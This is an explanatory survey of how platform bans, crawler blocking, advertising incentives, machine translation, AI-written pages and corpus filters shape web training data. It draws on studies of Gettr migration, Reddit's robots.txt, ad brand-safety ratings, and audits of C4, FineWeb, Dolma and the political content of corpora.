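The two groups posted about similar topics on Gettr, and their posts had almost the same median toxicity score (0.05 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Users with accounts on both Gettr and Twitter were more toxic on Twitter, with a median score of 0.09, partly because they could argue with opponents there. Their tweets mentioned 132 Democratic politicians, only one of whom had a known Gettr account. Text from Gettr would therefore contain one side's statements with few replies from the other. It would also contain more about election fraud, vaccine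 mandates and the war in Ukraine than the same people's tweets.

The comparison between banned and unbanned users covers only verified accounts, which tend to be more active than others, and leaves out banned people who never joined Gettr or who joined under another name. It doesn't show what share of banned Twitter users' writing moved to Gettr, went elsewhere or stopped.

### When a site loses its host or its name

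Companies that provide web hosting, domain names or protection against cyberattacks can also cut off a whole site. In *Bad Gateway*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Squire tracked how this affected four extremist websites and forums. The League campaigns for such removals, and the evidence is mostly popularity rankings, but some of the effects are large.

The neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer changed its domain name at least 16 times after 2017, and some names lasted only days. Its readership never fully recovered. When the message board 8chan changed its domain name in 2015, it could redirect visitors from the old address, and its popularity recovered within a month. In August 2019 it lost its domain name without a redirect, stayed down for most of the next three months, and never regained its former popularity.

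Changing domain names should reduce a site's presence in Common Crawl even more than its readership. Each new domain starts with the lowest page limit and none of the old domain's incoming links, so its centrality is almost zero. The Daily Stormer also keeps a copy on the dark web, which visitors can reach only with special software.

Advance warning makes a ban less disruptive. Reddit restricted The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, before banning it in June 2020. By then, its members had a working website of their own. Even so, Squire reports that the new site attracted only about 20% as many users as the Reddit forum.

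### Which platforms a crawler can read

Moving text to an open site matters more if the original platform is closed to crawlers. Facebook blocks Common Crawl. Reddit was open to crawlers for most of its history, but its robots.txt file has disallowed all crawlers since about 25 June 2024 (Willison, 2024). Google, which licenses Reddit's posts, reportedly for $60 million, appears to receive a different file.

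Reddit denied that the deal was the reason. A representative told 9to5Google that the block applies to all crawlers whose operators won't promise to keep Reddit's data out of AI training. Reddit also blocks or slows down bots that have no agreement with the company, according to Engadget's *Reddit puts AI scrapers on notice*. It originally exempted the Internet Archive but withdrew the exemption in August 2025.

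CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, obeys Reddit's robots.txt restrictions, so Common Crawl's releases since mid-2024 should contain almost no new Reddit threads. When Reddit banned FatPeopleHate in 2015, the community moved from one crawlable site to another. If a community that Reddit bans today regroups on an open forum, the ban could bring its text into Common Crawl, while the communities that Reddit tolerates stay out.

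Courts are still deciding how much force these barriers have. Reddit has sued Anthropic over scraping, and *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic failed to keep the case in federal court in September 2026. The judge found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic. In a second case, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a scraping company, of copying its posts from Google's search results and selling them to the AI company Perplexity. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a judge in Manhattan let most of that case proceed. Masnick (2026) criticizes the lawsuit, arguing that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi took them from Google, not Reddit.

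Reddit earns most of its money from advertising, but investors also want it to sell data. Its shares fell 21% after it announced no new AI licences with its second-quarter results for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

Mekacher and colleagues could not study what some banned users tweeted after Elon Musk reinstated them, because X, formerly Twitter, had ended the data service it used to offer academics.

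Gaining or losing access to a platform could tilt a corpus politically, because platforms attract people with different politics. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) examined the news sites that users linked to during the 2020 and 2024 US elections. Reddit's political communities leaned clearly left in both years. In 2024, Bluesky was strongly left-leaning and Truth Social was far to the right. Twitter moved right between the two elections, and its 2024 users combined with Bluesky's looked much like Twitter's users in 2020. A developer could have found both groups on Twitter in 2020 but would now need access to Bluesky too, and losing either platform would remove mostly one side. A company with a Reddit licence would gain left-leaning political discussion that competitors without one lack. Nobody has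 measured the size of these effects in a corpus.

### Whose posts disappear by mistake

The migration studies offer little evidence on mistaken removals. To count them, a researcher needs the removed posts, which platforms rarely release, and an independent judgment of each one. Mekacher and colleagues couldn't see the tweets that had led to the bans. Banned and unbanned users behaved alike on Gettr, which might mean that Twitter punished some people and spared others for the same conduct, or the banned users may have behaved worse on Twitter than they did afterwards.

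Removal counts alone don't show whether a moderation tool makes more mistakes with one group's posts than with another's. Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each, and 100 of group A's posts and 50 of group B's break the rules. The tool catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts. A loses 108 posts and B loses 64, but only 18 of A's and 19 of B's were harmless. Now suppose each group breaks the rules in 50 posts, but the tool misreads B's slang and wrongly removes 6% of its harmless posts. A loses 64 posts, 19 of them harmless, and B loses 102, 57 of them harmless. In both cases one group loses 64 posts and the other just over 100, but only in the second does the tool remove harmless posts at different rates.

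Mekacher and colleagues cite research finding that right-wing American users were more likely both to share questionable news sources and to lose their accounts. A higher suspension rate could therefore reflect biased enforcement, more rule-breaking or both.

Whether a ban counts as a mistake also depends on who owns the platform. After Musk bought Twitter, about a third of the banned accounts in the Gettr study returned to it.

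### How to follow a ban into a crawl

There appears to be no published study that traces a ban into Common Crawl or a training corpus. The data for one already exist. Reddit and Voat both put a community's name in the address of its pages, and Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in each release. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose communities that Reddit banned, and similar ones that it left alone.
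2. Use existing collections of Reddit and Voat posts to establish how much each community wrote every month.
3. Look up its pages on both sites in every Common Crawl release for two years before and after the ban.
4. Download those pages, remove duplicates and count the words, since one page may hold a single comment or hundreds.
5. Calculate how the banned communities' share of the captured text changed, and subtract the change for the others.
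6. Repeat the count in a filtered corpus such as FineWeb, to see what developers would have kept.

Searching by address is much more reliable than searching by content. Ahmed used key phrases to look for Voat posts about moving from Reddit. Only 20% of the posts the phrases matched were about moving, and the search missed 87% of the posts that were.

GreatAwakening would make a better first case than FatPeopleHate. In 2015, Common Crawl still relied on addresses donated by the search company blekko, so a change in its captures might have been unrelated to Reddit. By September 2018, it had its own map of links. The researcher would also have to check the index against the archive files, because the public search tool has wrongly shown no captures for more than 1,000 domains.

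If GreatAwakening's text disappeared from the Reddit captures and little of it appeared in the Voat captures, the ban would have removed most of it from the crawl, even though thousands of its members were still posting. If the Voat captures replaced the lost text, a developer could have trained on as much QAnon text after the ban as before it. Most of that text would have come from a single site, which a domain filter could drop.

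## How advertising income changes what is written and what stays online

Advertising income influences which pages are worth writing and, later, whether their owners keep paying to host them. Its effect begins earlier than that of moderation, because platforms can ban text only after someone has published it.

Ads rarely reach a training corpus because a reader's browser usually loads them separately from the page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined ads from more than 30 networks and exchanges and found that they don't survive scraping. The analysis left out sponsored articles and affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission on sales. Publishers build these into the page, so a crawler can save them.

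### What a page earns and what it costs

When a reader opens a page, the publisher's software offers the ad space to an exchange, which holds an auction while the page loads. Software acting for each advertiser estimates what the view is worth and bids. The winner's ad appears and its payment passes back to the publisher, as *Tracing Information Flows Between Ad Exchanges Using Retargeted Ads* (2018) describes. Publishers usually earn money per thousand views or per click, but some advertisers pay only if the reader buys something or signs up. Publishers prefer payment per view because they receive it whatever the reader does next, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (2022).

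The cheapest pages now cost almost nothing to write. To test a detector of AI-written websites, He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, had language models write new text for 1,172 sites of about 15 pages each, on a budget of $300. That is at most 1.7 cents a page. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) gives the average prices that publishers received for different kinds of ad, which imply the following:

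| Ad | Income per 1,000 views | Views needed to earn 1.7 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile banner | $0.26 | 65 |
| Skyscraper (a tall strip beside the text) | $0.93 | 18 |
| Half-page | $5.65 | 3 |

A page with one skyscraper ad earns back the cost of its AI-written text after 18 views. If a journalist's article cost $200 (an invented figure), the page would need about 215,000 views to earn that back from the same ad.

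The estimate leaves out hosting and the cost of attracting readers. Commercial AI site builders charged $20 to $120 per site, far more than the text cost. Income also depends on who is reading. Skyscraper ads earned $0.99 per thousand views when advertisers could track the reader and $0.23 when they couldn't. Other differences between the two sets of views must explain some of that gap, since studies cited in *Paying for Privacy* (2024) put the effect of tracking at 8% to 52%. Readers with ad blockers usually bring in nothing, which weakens publishers' incentive to produce high-quality content, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). But on two pages with the same ads and kind of readers, the $200 article still needs nearly 12,000 times as many views as the AI-written one to earn back its cost.

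### News that advertisers avoid

Advertisers concerned about brand safety rely on companies that rate pages. If a page fails an advertiser's requirements, the advertiser's bidding software doesn't bid. Suppose three advertisers would pay $5, $3 and $1 per thousand views, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. If the first two avoid stories about war, a war story still carries an ad but earns $1 instead of $5, so counting the ads on the page wouldn't reveal the loss.

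Early tools looked for keywords, so they could rate an article on breast cancer research unsafe because of the word "breast". Newer ones use language-processing software to judge the whole text. In *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) collected the ratings that three leading companies gave to 3,219 articles on 51 popular news domains. Overall, 44% of the articles were rated unsafe by at least one company, with 52% at general news sites and 33% at sites devoted to one subject, such as finance or cars.

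Integral Ad Science and Oracle often disagreed. Integral Ad Science flagged 54% of the articles it rated and Oracle 22%, partly because Integral Ad Science screens for more subjects, including protests, pollution and infectious diseases. They agreed on only four of the 31 articles that either company flagged for hate speech. Some ratings were plainly wrong. Oracle linked a New Yorker article about Black identity to crime, and Integral Ad Science rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high-risk for drugs. Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a tool that rated social media personalities as less "family friendly" for using words such as "gay" and "queer".

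Advertisers choose which ratings to act on, so the 44% isn't the share of articles that lose income. Some advertisers avoid any flagged page, while a beer company might avoid only stories about alcohol abuse. The best-known estimate of the loss comes from CHEQ, which sold ad-screening software. It estimated that excessive keyword blocking cost US news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, when they earned $12 billion from digital ads. If that is right, they lost about 19% of what they could have earned, though some of the money may have moved to other pages on the same sites.

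For a training corpus, the difference in ad income between subjects matters more than the total. If ads earn $1 per thousand views on a war story and $5 on a recipe, 100,000 views of each earn the publisher $100 and $500. An editor who wants more ad income will commission more recipes. But a newspaper may cover a war at a loss because its subscribers expect it or its editors think it important. Smith and colleagues measured ratings, not income or later coverage, so their results don't show whether publishers write less about the subjects that advertisers avoid. A better test would compare ad-funded and subscription-funded newspapers before and after a rating company added a new category.

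Advertisers can also block whole domains or particular sellers of ad space. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) describes how misinformation sites get around these blocks by pooling their ad space with that of other sites, so that buyers can't easily tell where an ad will appear. In *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022), Papadogiannakis, Markatos and Papadopoulos found that large ad networks, including Google's, had direct relationships with more than 40% of the fake-news sites they studied. *Before & After* (2024) reports that ads from 23 Fortune 500 companies appeared on misinformation sites, and that one user saw ads for the shopping site Temu on 86 of these sites.

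A newspaper can therefore lose income from accurate reporting on a massacre because advertisers are cautious, while a site that invents news keeps its ads. None of these studies compares what the two earn for the same number of readers.

### Losing ads on YouTube

Demonetization means cutting off advertising income from content that stays online. YouTube doesn't publish a list of demonetized videos, so researchers load a video repeatedly and check for ads. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) used this method on videos promoting conspiracy theories. Among those that showed any ads, each visit had roughly a 20% chance of producing one, compared with almost 50% for ordinary videos. At 20%, the chance of seeing no ads in 30 visits is about 0.1%. Yet 182 channels had some videos with ads and others that showed none after at least 30 visits. YouTube had probably demonetized the videos without ads.

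Channels that had probably lost their ads also had more videos removed for breaking YouTube's rules, 32% compared with 17%, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of lost income.

Creators can replace ad income with donations, merchandise or sponsorship. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) found that channels with these sources of income tended to produce more content, and concluded that demonetization may be a weak way to moderate. The extra income may not have caused the extra videos, since creators who post more have more reason to seek other income. Both studies also concern video, which enters a text corpus only if someone transcribes it.

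### Machine-translated pages

Ads can also reward people for publishing as many pages as possible, and many did so before chatbots existed. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from Common Crawl releases between December 2017 and February 2020. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another and found that groups with more languages had worse translations. Groups with two languages averaged 74.5 on an automatic measure of quality, while groups with at least eight averaged 68.3. This suggests that software had translated most of the large groups.

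About 57% of the sentences in these groups appeared in three or more languages. This figure covers only translated sentences, and just 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones in the underlying crawls had any translation.

The effect is greatest in languages with little text online. Suppose a company machine-translates 500 English articles into a language that has 1,000 pages of its own. The articles might make up 0.05% of a million English pages, but their translations would make up a third of all pages in the smaller language. In Thompson and colleagues' data, translated sentences in the ten languages with the least text appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for those in the ten languages with the most.

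Topics also vary with the number of languages a sentence appears in. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. News fell from 12.2% to 9.5%, and law and government from 7.2% to 4.8%. A large part of the text in many smaller languages may therefore come from English-language advice columns, and relatively little from their speakers' own public life.

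The link to advertising is the weakest part of this evidence. Thompson and colleagues looked at 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences and traced most to low-quality articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or buying a first boat. They inferred that the publishers wanted ad income, but didn't measure whether the pages carried ads. Common Crawl may also overrepresent translations, because it follows links from one language version of a page to another.

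### How much of the web AI now writes

Recent estimates of AI's share of web content range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in every language and corrected for the detectors' errors. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published English pages, using the Internet Archive's first copy of each. The marketing firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl for *Five Percent*, its study of new articles, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

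| Source | What it counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
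| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 (mainly AI-written) | About 50% |

The AI-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while the AI-written share of all pages has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true because new pages replace older ones that contain less AI text. Suppose AI writes half of all new pages, and new pages replace a fifth of the web each year. If AI text starts at 10% of all pages, it reaches 18% after a year.

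The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies ran the same detector on the same archive a month apart. Unlike the 10%, the 33% covers only pages with at least 500 characters of clean text, about 58% of all captures. If the remaining pages contained no AI text, the share among all English pages would be about 19%. The detector catches about 73% of fully AI-written English text, so it would flag about 14% of all English pages. Pew Research Center's published method also seems to have been stricter. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other study's setting wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. A stricter setting misses more AI text, which could explain the remaining difference between 14% and 10%.

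The 24% estimate has weaknesses too. In tests, the detector caught only 36% of AI-written text in languages other than English, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests didn't cover. The 17% estimate for non-English pages is therefore much less certain than the one for English. It also leaves out most of the machine translation that Thompson and colleagues found, because the researchers treated every detection in pre-2022 text as a mistake. In smaller languages, the total share of machine-made text could be much higher than 17%.

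AI text is most common on the least central domains, where it appears on 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most central. It also appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Developers could give more weight to low-ranked domains to reduce the bias towards well-linked sites and include more small communities, but they would also take in more AI text.

### Who profits from AI-written sites

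In a study of 117,069 English sites in Common Crawl, He and Govindan classified whole websites instead of pages. They scored at least 15 pages from each site and labeled the site AI-dominated if most of its prose appeared to come from a language model. They gave that label to 7.3% of all the sites, but to 20.9% of those whose earliest sampled page dated from the first half of 2026. The paper's summary describes the 20.9% as a share of all sites archived in that period, which is easy to misread as including older sites.

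About 80% of the AI-dominated sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of the others. Google's AdSense appeared on 16.9% of AI-dominated sites and 12.1% of the rest, but many of the AI-dominated sites belonged to businesses such as plumbers and clinics that wanted customers rather than ad income. Links for donations or paid subscriptions were rarer on AI-dominated sites (3.1% compared with 8.6%), which suggests that their owners don't expect readers to return.

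Some owners publish mainly for ads. The largest group that He and Govindan found had more than 290,000 posts across 18 sites, all paid through one AdSense account. Each site had a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait, and one site covered only eggs. At 1.7 cents a page, the text for all 18 sites would cost about $5,000. Another group of 32 sites carried no ads. They existed to link to other sites, whose owners paid for the links to improve their search rankings.

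Search engines send readers to AI-dominated sites. In 2025, He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing, and for 44% of them the top ten results included at least one such site. These sites ranked about as high as the others.

Ordinary corpus filters don't necessarily remove this AI-written text. Every page that He and Govindan analyzed had passed the quality rules of Dolma, an open training corpus. Those rules check for faults such as repetition and missing punctuation, which aren't typical of modern language models. A developer could add an AI detector, but the free one that He and Govindan used missed every test site written by several 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector identified all the AI-written pages in a small test, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one. These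 results don't establish how much AI-written text is in any finished corpus.

### A more cheerful web

AI text also differs in tone. Dolezal and colleagues scored pages for positive sentiment from 0 to 1. Pages written with AI averaged 0.70, and the rest averaged 0.34. If 35% of new pages are written with AI and the others haven't changed, the average for new pages rises from 0.34 to 0.47. AI pages were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. The researchers found no significant sign that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or its style more uniform, although most Americans they surveyed believed it had done both.

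Some of the difference in tone may come from the type of page rather than from the models. Businesses use AI text more than personal sites do, and a plumber's description of his own services is cheerful whoever writes it. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare AI and human pages of the same type. Whichever cause is larger, the share of a corpus that is positive about its subject grows if ad-funded and promotional pages grow fastest.

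### Lost traffic and abandoned sites

Publishers also lose ad income when AI answers replace visits from search. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, an opinion article by Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), describes this loss but doesn't estimate its size. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Jason Kint that visits from Google fell 7% in a year. Kint heads Digital Content Next, the publishers' group that later sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, so the figure comes from one side of the dispute.

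Even a modest fall in traffic affects expensive text more than cheap text. An article that cost $200 and just covered its costs with 215,000 views would lose $14 if its traffic fell by 7%. An AI-written page with 200 views would drop to 186, still ten times what it needs to pay for its text. The effect could be reversed if AI answers mainly replace generic advice, which many AI-written sites publish. Measuring this would require separate traffic figures for the two kinds of site.

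Pages also disappear for reasons unrelated to advertising. The German university sites that Common Crawl researchers studied don't depend on ads, but only 73% of their pages survived from one year to the next. If that rate held for five years, about a fifth of the pages would remain. A count of dead links therefore can't show how many pages were lost because their income fell.

Sometimes a new owner fills an abandoned site with AI text. Of the AI-dominated sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 1,669 had existed before 2023, and a third of those had been unused or inactive before the AI text appeared. In 1997, CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies. The site later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos, so a developer who used only recent crawls could collect those posts and nothing from the Center.

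## What counts of finished corpora show

A few developers publish their finished corpora, so researchers can examine the text a model learned from. But a large corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read, and each way of summarizing it introduces its own errors.

### Three ways to inspect a corpus

The simplest method is to count the text from each website. Many corpora store each document's web address, so the count can be nearly exact. Errors arise when researchers use the address to guess who wrote the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the first detailed audit of C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, used the location of a site's server as a stand-in for its author's country. The United States hosted 51.3% of the sampled pages. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers but hosted only 0.03% as many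 pages as the United States. Some of this gap is real, but many sites run in foreign data centers, so the method undercounts Nigerian authors by an unknown amount.

A second method is to search for particular words. This reliably finds texts that contain the words, but not texts about a subject. A search for "lethal injection" misses an essay on the death penalty that never uses the phrase, and may return a page about putting down a horse.

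To measure dialect, political leaning or stance, researchers usually run a classifier on a random sample and check some of its labels by hand. With 200,000 documents, the sampling error is small. The classifier's mistakes matter more, especially when the trait is rare. If 100 of 100,000 documents are in a certain dialect, a classifier that finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest will produce about 500 false matches, so about 85% of the documents it flags will be mistakes.

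### The first audit of C4

Dodge and colleagues published C4 at three levels of filtering, which let them examine what the filters had removed.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, otherwise unfiltered | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The largest source in the final version was Google's patent site, followed by Wikipedia. The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and The Guardian were also near the top. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine translations. US military websites supplied 34 million tokens.

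The blocklist removed every document that contained a listed word, such as "sex" or "porn". Its original purpose was to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

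When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed documents checked by hand, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

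The blocklist also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on 60 million tweets, their locations and US census data assigned these labels. In the final corpus, it labeled 97.8% of documents as white-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later tested the same classifier by asking three native speakers of African American English to judge C4 texts it had flagged. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate therefore covers both real African American English and pages about hip-hop.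 But the researchers also used a separate tool to detect grammatical features such as the "be" in "He be driving", and all 17 features were less common after the blocklist was applied. This supports the claim that the blocklist removed the dialect disproportionately, but it does not support the exact 42% rate.

The audit also found that tone depended on the source. In paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people, 73.2% of the words with a positive or negative tone were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arabs. The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in articles from The New York Times and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera. A developer who changed the proportions of the two news sources would therefore change how the corpus describes both groups, without adding or removing a topic.

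### Whose writing passes the quality filters

C4 was filtered with fixed rules, but OpenAI filtered GPT-3's data with a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. Documents that resembled the first group were more likely to be kept.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They matched the schools to census data, which is impossible for most web pages. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small, but the study estimates that, combined, they would put a fully urban school about 11 percentage points above a fully rural one if homes in its area cost four times as much and 60% of adults had degrees instead of 20%. All the factors together explained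 only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject made a bigger difference to the scores. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. The scores also matched ordinary judgments of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

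In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to websites in general. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and locations. They then took another page from each site and ran ten quality and language filters on it. One filter, a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, checks such things as length, repetition and the number of symbols.

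| Sites compared | Least removed by the Gopher rules | Most removed |
|---|---|---|
| By topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| By owner's occupation | Counsellors, 16% | Jewelry designers, 42% |
| By region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Some heavily filtered groups, such as fashion sites and online stores, had many pages that listed product names and probably relied on pictures. Survival rates differ much more by occupation than by region. Based on those rates, the Gopher rules increase the ratio of counsellors' pages to jewelry designers' by 45%, but the ratio of Northern European pages to East Asian ones by only 7%. Language filters can add to the regional losses, because they may reject English pages from countries where websites mix languages.

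This method covers only sites with an "about" page, and three-quarters of them belonged to organizations. It also relies on what people chose to say about themselves, so Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender.

### African American English in FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma

The filters in these early audits date from 2019 to 2021. Deas and colleagues also ran the dialect classifier on newer corpora, sampling the largest ones.

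| Corpus | Documents labeled African American English, per million |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,800 |
| Dolma | 1,200 |
| C4 without the blocklist | 1,100 |
| C4 | 700 |
| FineWeb | 300 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 100 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 9 |

The true numbers are probably lower, because the native speakers rejected more than half of the C4 labels they checked. The ranking still suggests that some newer corpora have less of the dialect than C4. RedPajama-v2, which has the most, is relatively lightly filtered.

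The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is the most informative because both come from the same crawled pages. An educational classifier selected FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, so the thirtyfold difference must come mainly from that classifier, not from moderation, links or paywalls. Some of the difference is expected, because some of the text the dialect classifier finds is song lyrics, and an educational filter would reject most lyrics in any dialect.

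Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English, especially in lyrics and social media posts. They also report that more than a quarter of the African American English in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce. That figure is less certain, because the native speakers who judged the texts often disagreed about what was appropriate.

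### The political balance of training data

The most detailed study of politics in these corpora is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), who examined the data for three open models: Olmo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI), Falcon 2 and Pythia. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, then had two language models label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model gave a document a political label, that label stood. The neutral label covered everything without a clear lean, so most neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

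| Data | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
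| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The imbalance is greatest in the post-training data, which has less political text overall.

The reliability of these ratios depends on the classifier. In a test on expert-labeled news articles, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests the real imbalance may be greater than the table shows. But 39% of the test articles were neutral, compared with about 94% of Dolma 3. If the classifier wrongly gave a political label to 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents, nearly a third of its political labels would be wrong. In the news test, roughly equal numbers of articles were wrongly labeled left-leaning and right-leaning. If the same is true of Dolma 3, the real ratio is still above 1.8. The imbalance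 would disappear only if nearly all the wrong labels were left-leaning.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the result by counting documents from 94 popular US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of these documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. This adds less support than it seems to, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so their share would be 79% even if every outlet supplied the same number of documents.

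The labels also depend on where American parties stand. The classifier's instructions associate the left with regulation and social programs, and the right with lower taxes and traditional values. Another factor in the instructions is which aspects of an issue a document covers. Among common topics, renewable energy and gender equality appeared mainly in left-leaning documents, while Christianity and gun laws appeared mainly in right-leaning ones. A sermon or an energy agency's report might therefore count as partisan even if its author had no political aim.

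A single left-right ratio doesn't show how views differ from policy to policy. For eight issues, Ceron and colleagues used another language model to count documents that supported or opposed a policy. They calculated a score by subtracting the number opposed from the number in support and dividing by the total of both. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59. On free markets and deregulation, 397 were in favor and 1,153 against, a score of −0.49. The score for tighter immigration rules was only −0.09.

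*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, using a language model with several personas to label the text. Like the RefinedWeb study, it found a leftward lean on social topics such as abortion and LGBTQ rights. But it found a fairly even balance on economic topics, whereas about three-quarters of the RefinedWeb documents with a view on free markets opposed them. The two studies used different corpora, questions and labeling methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. The leftward lean is therefore better established on social topics than on economic ones.

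### Do models share the opinions in their training data?

Ceron and colleagues then compared these scores with the models' positions on the same eight issues. They calculated those positions from the models' responses to 239 policy statements, taken from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They asked each model about every statement 2,160 times, varying the wording.

The comparison uses Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

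| Model | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after pretraining | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 after training on example conversations | Those conversations | 0.96 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The result for Pythia isn't statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid. Olmo 3 already matched its data closely before post-training, which suggests that its political leanings did not come from post-training alone.

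These correlations are high, but they don't show that each model learned its opinions from its own corpus. The four pretraining corpora are so alike that a model could match one it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Their scores on the eight issues have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Dolma 3 has a correlation of 0.92 with Olmo 3 and 0.96 with RefinedWeb, so the correlation between Olmo 3 and RefinedWeb must be at least 0.76.

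Ceron and colleagues chose corpora that didn't share datasets, partly to rule out a common source. But Dolma 3 includes parts of datasets made from Common Crawl, and RefinedWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl, so both may contain the same pages. Shared pages can't fully explain the similarity between corpora, because The Pile takes most of its documents from elsewhere and its correlation with RefinedWeb is still 0.997. Published English may contain similar opinions wherever developers collect it, or the language model that labeled the documents may have made the same mistakes in every corpus.

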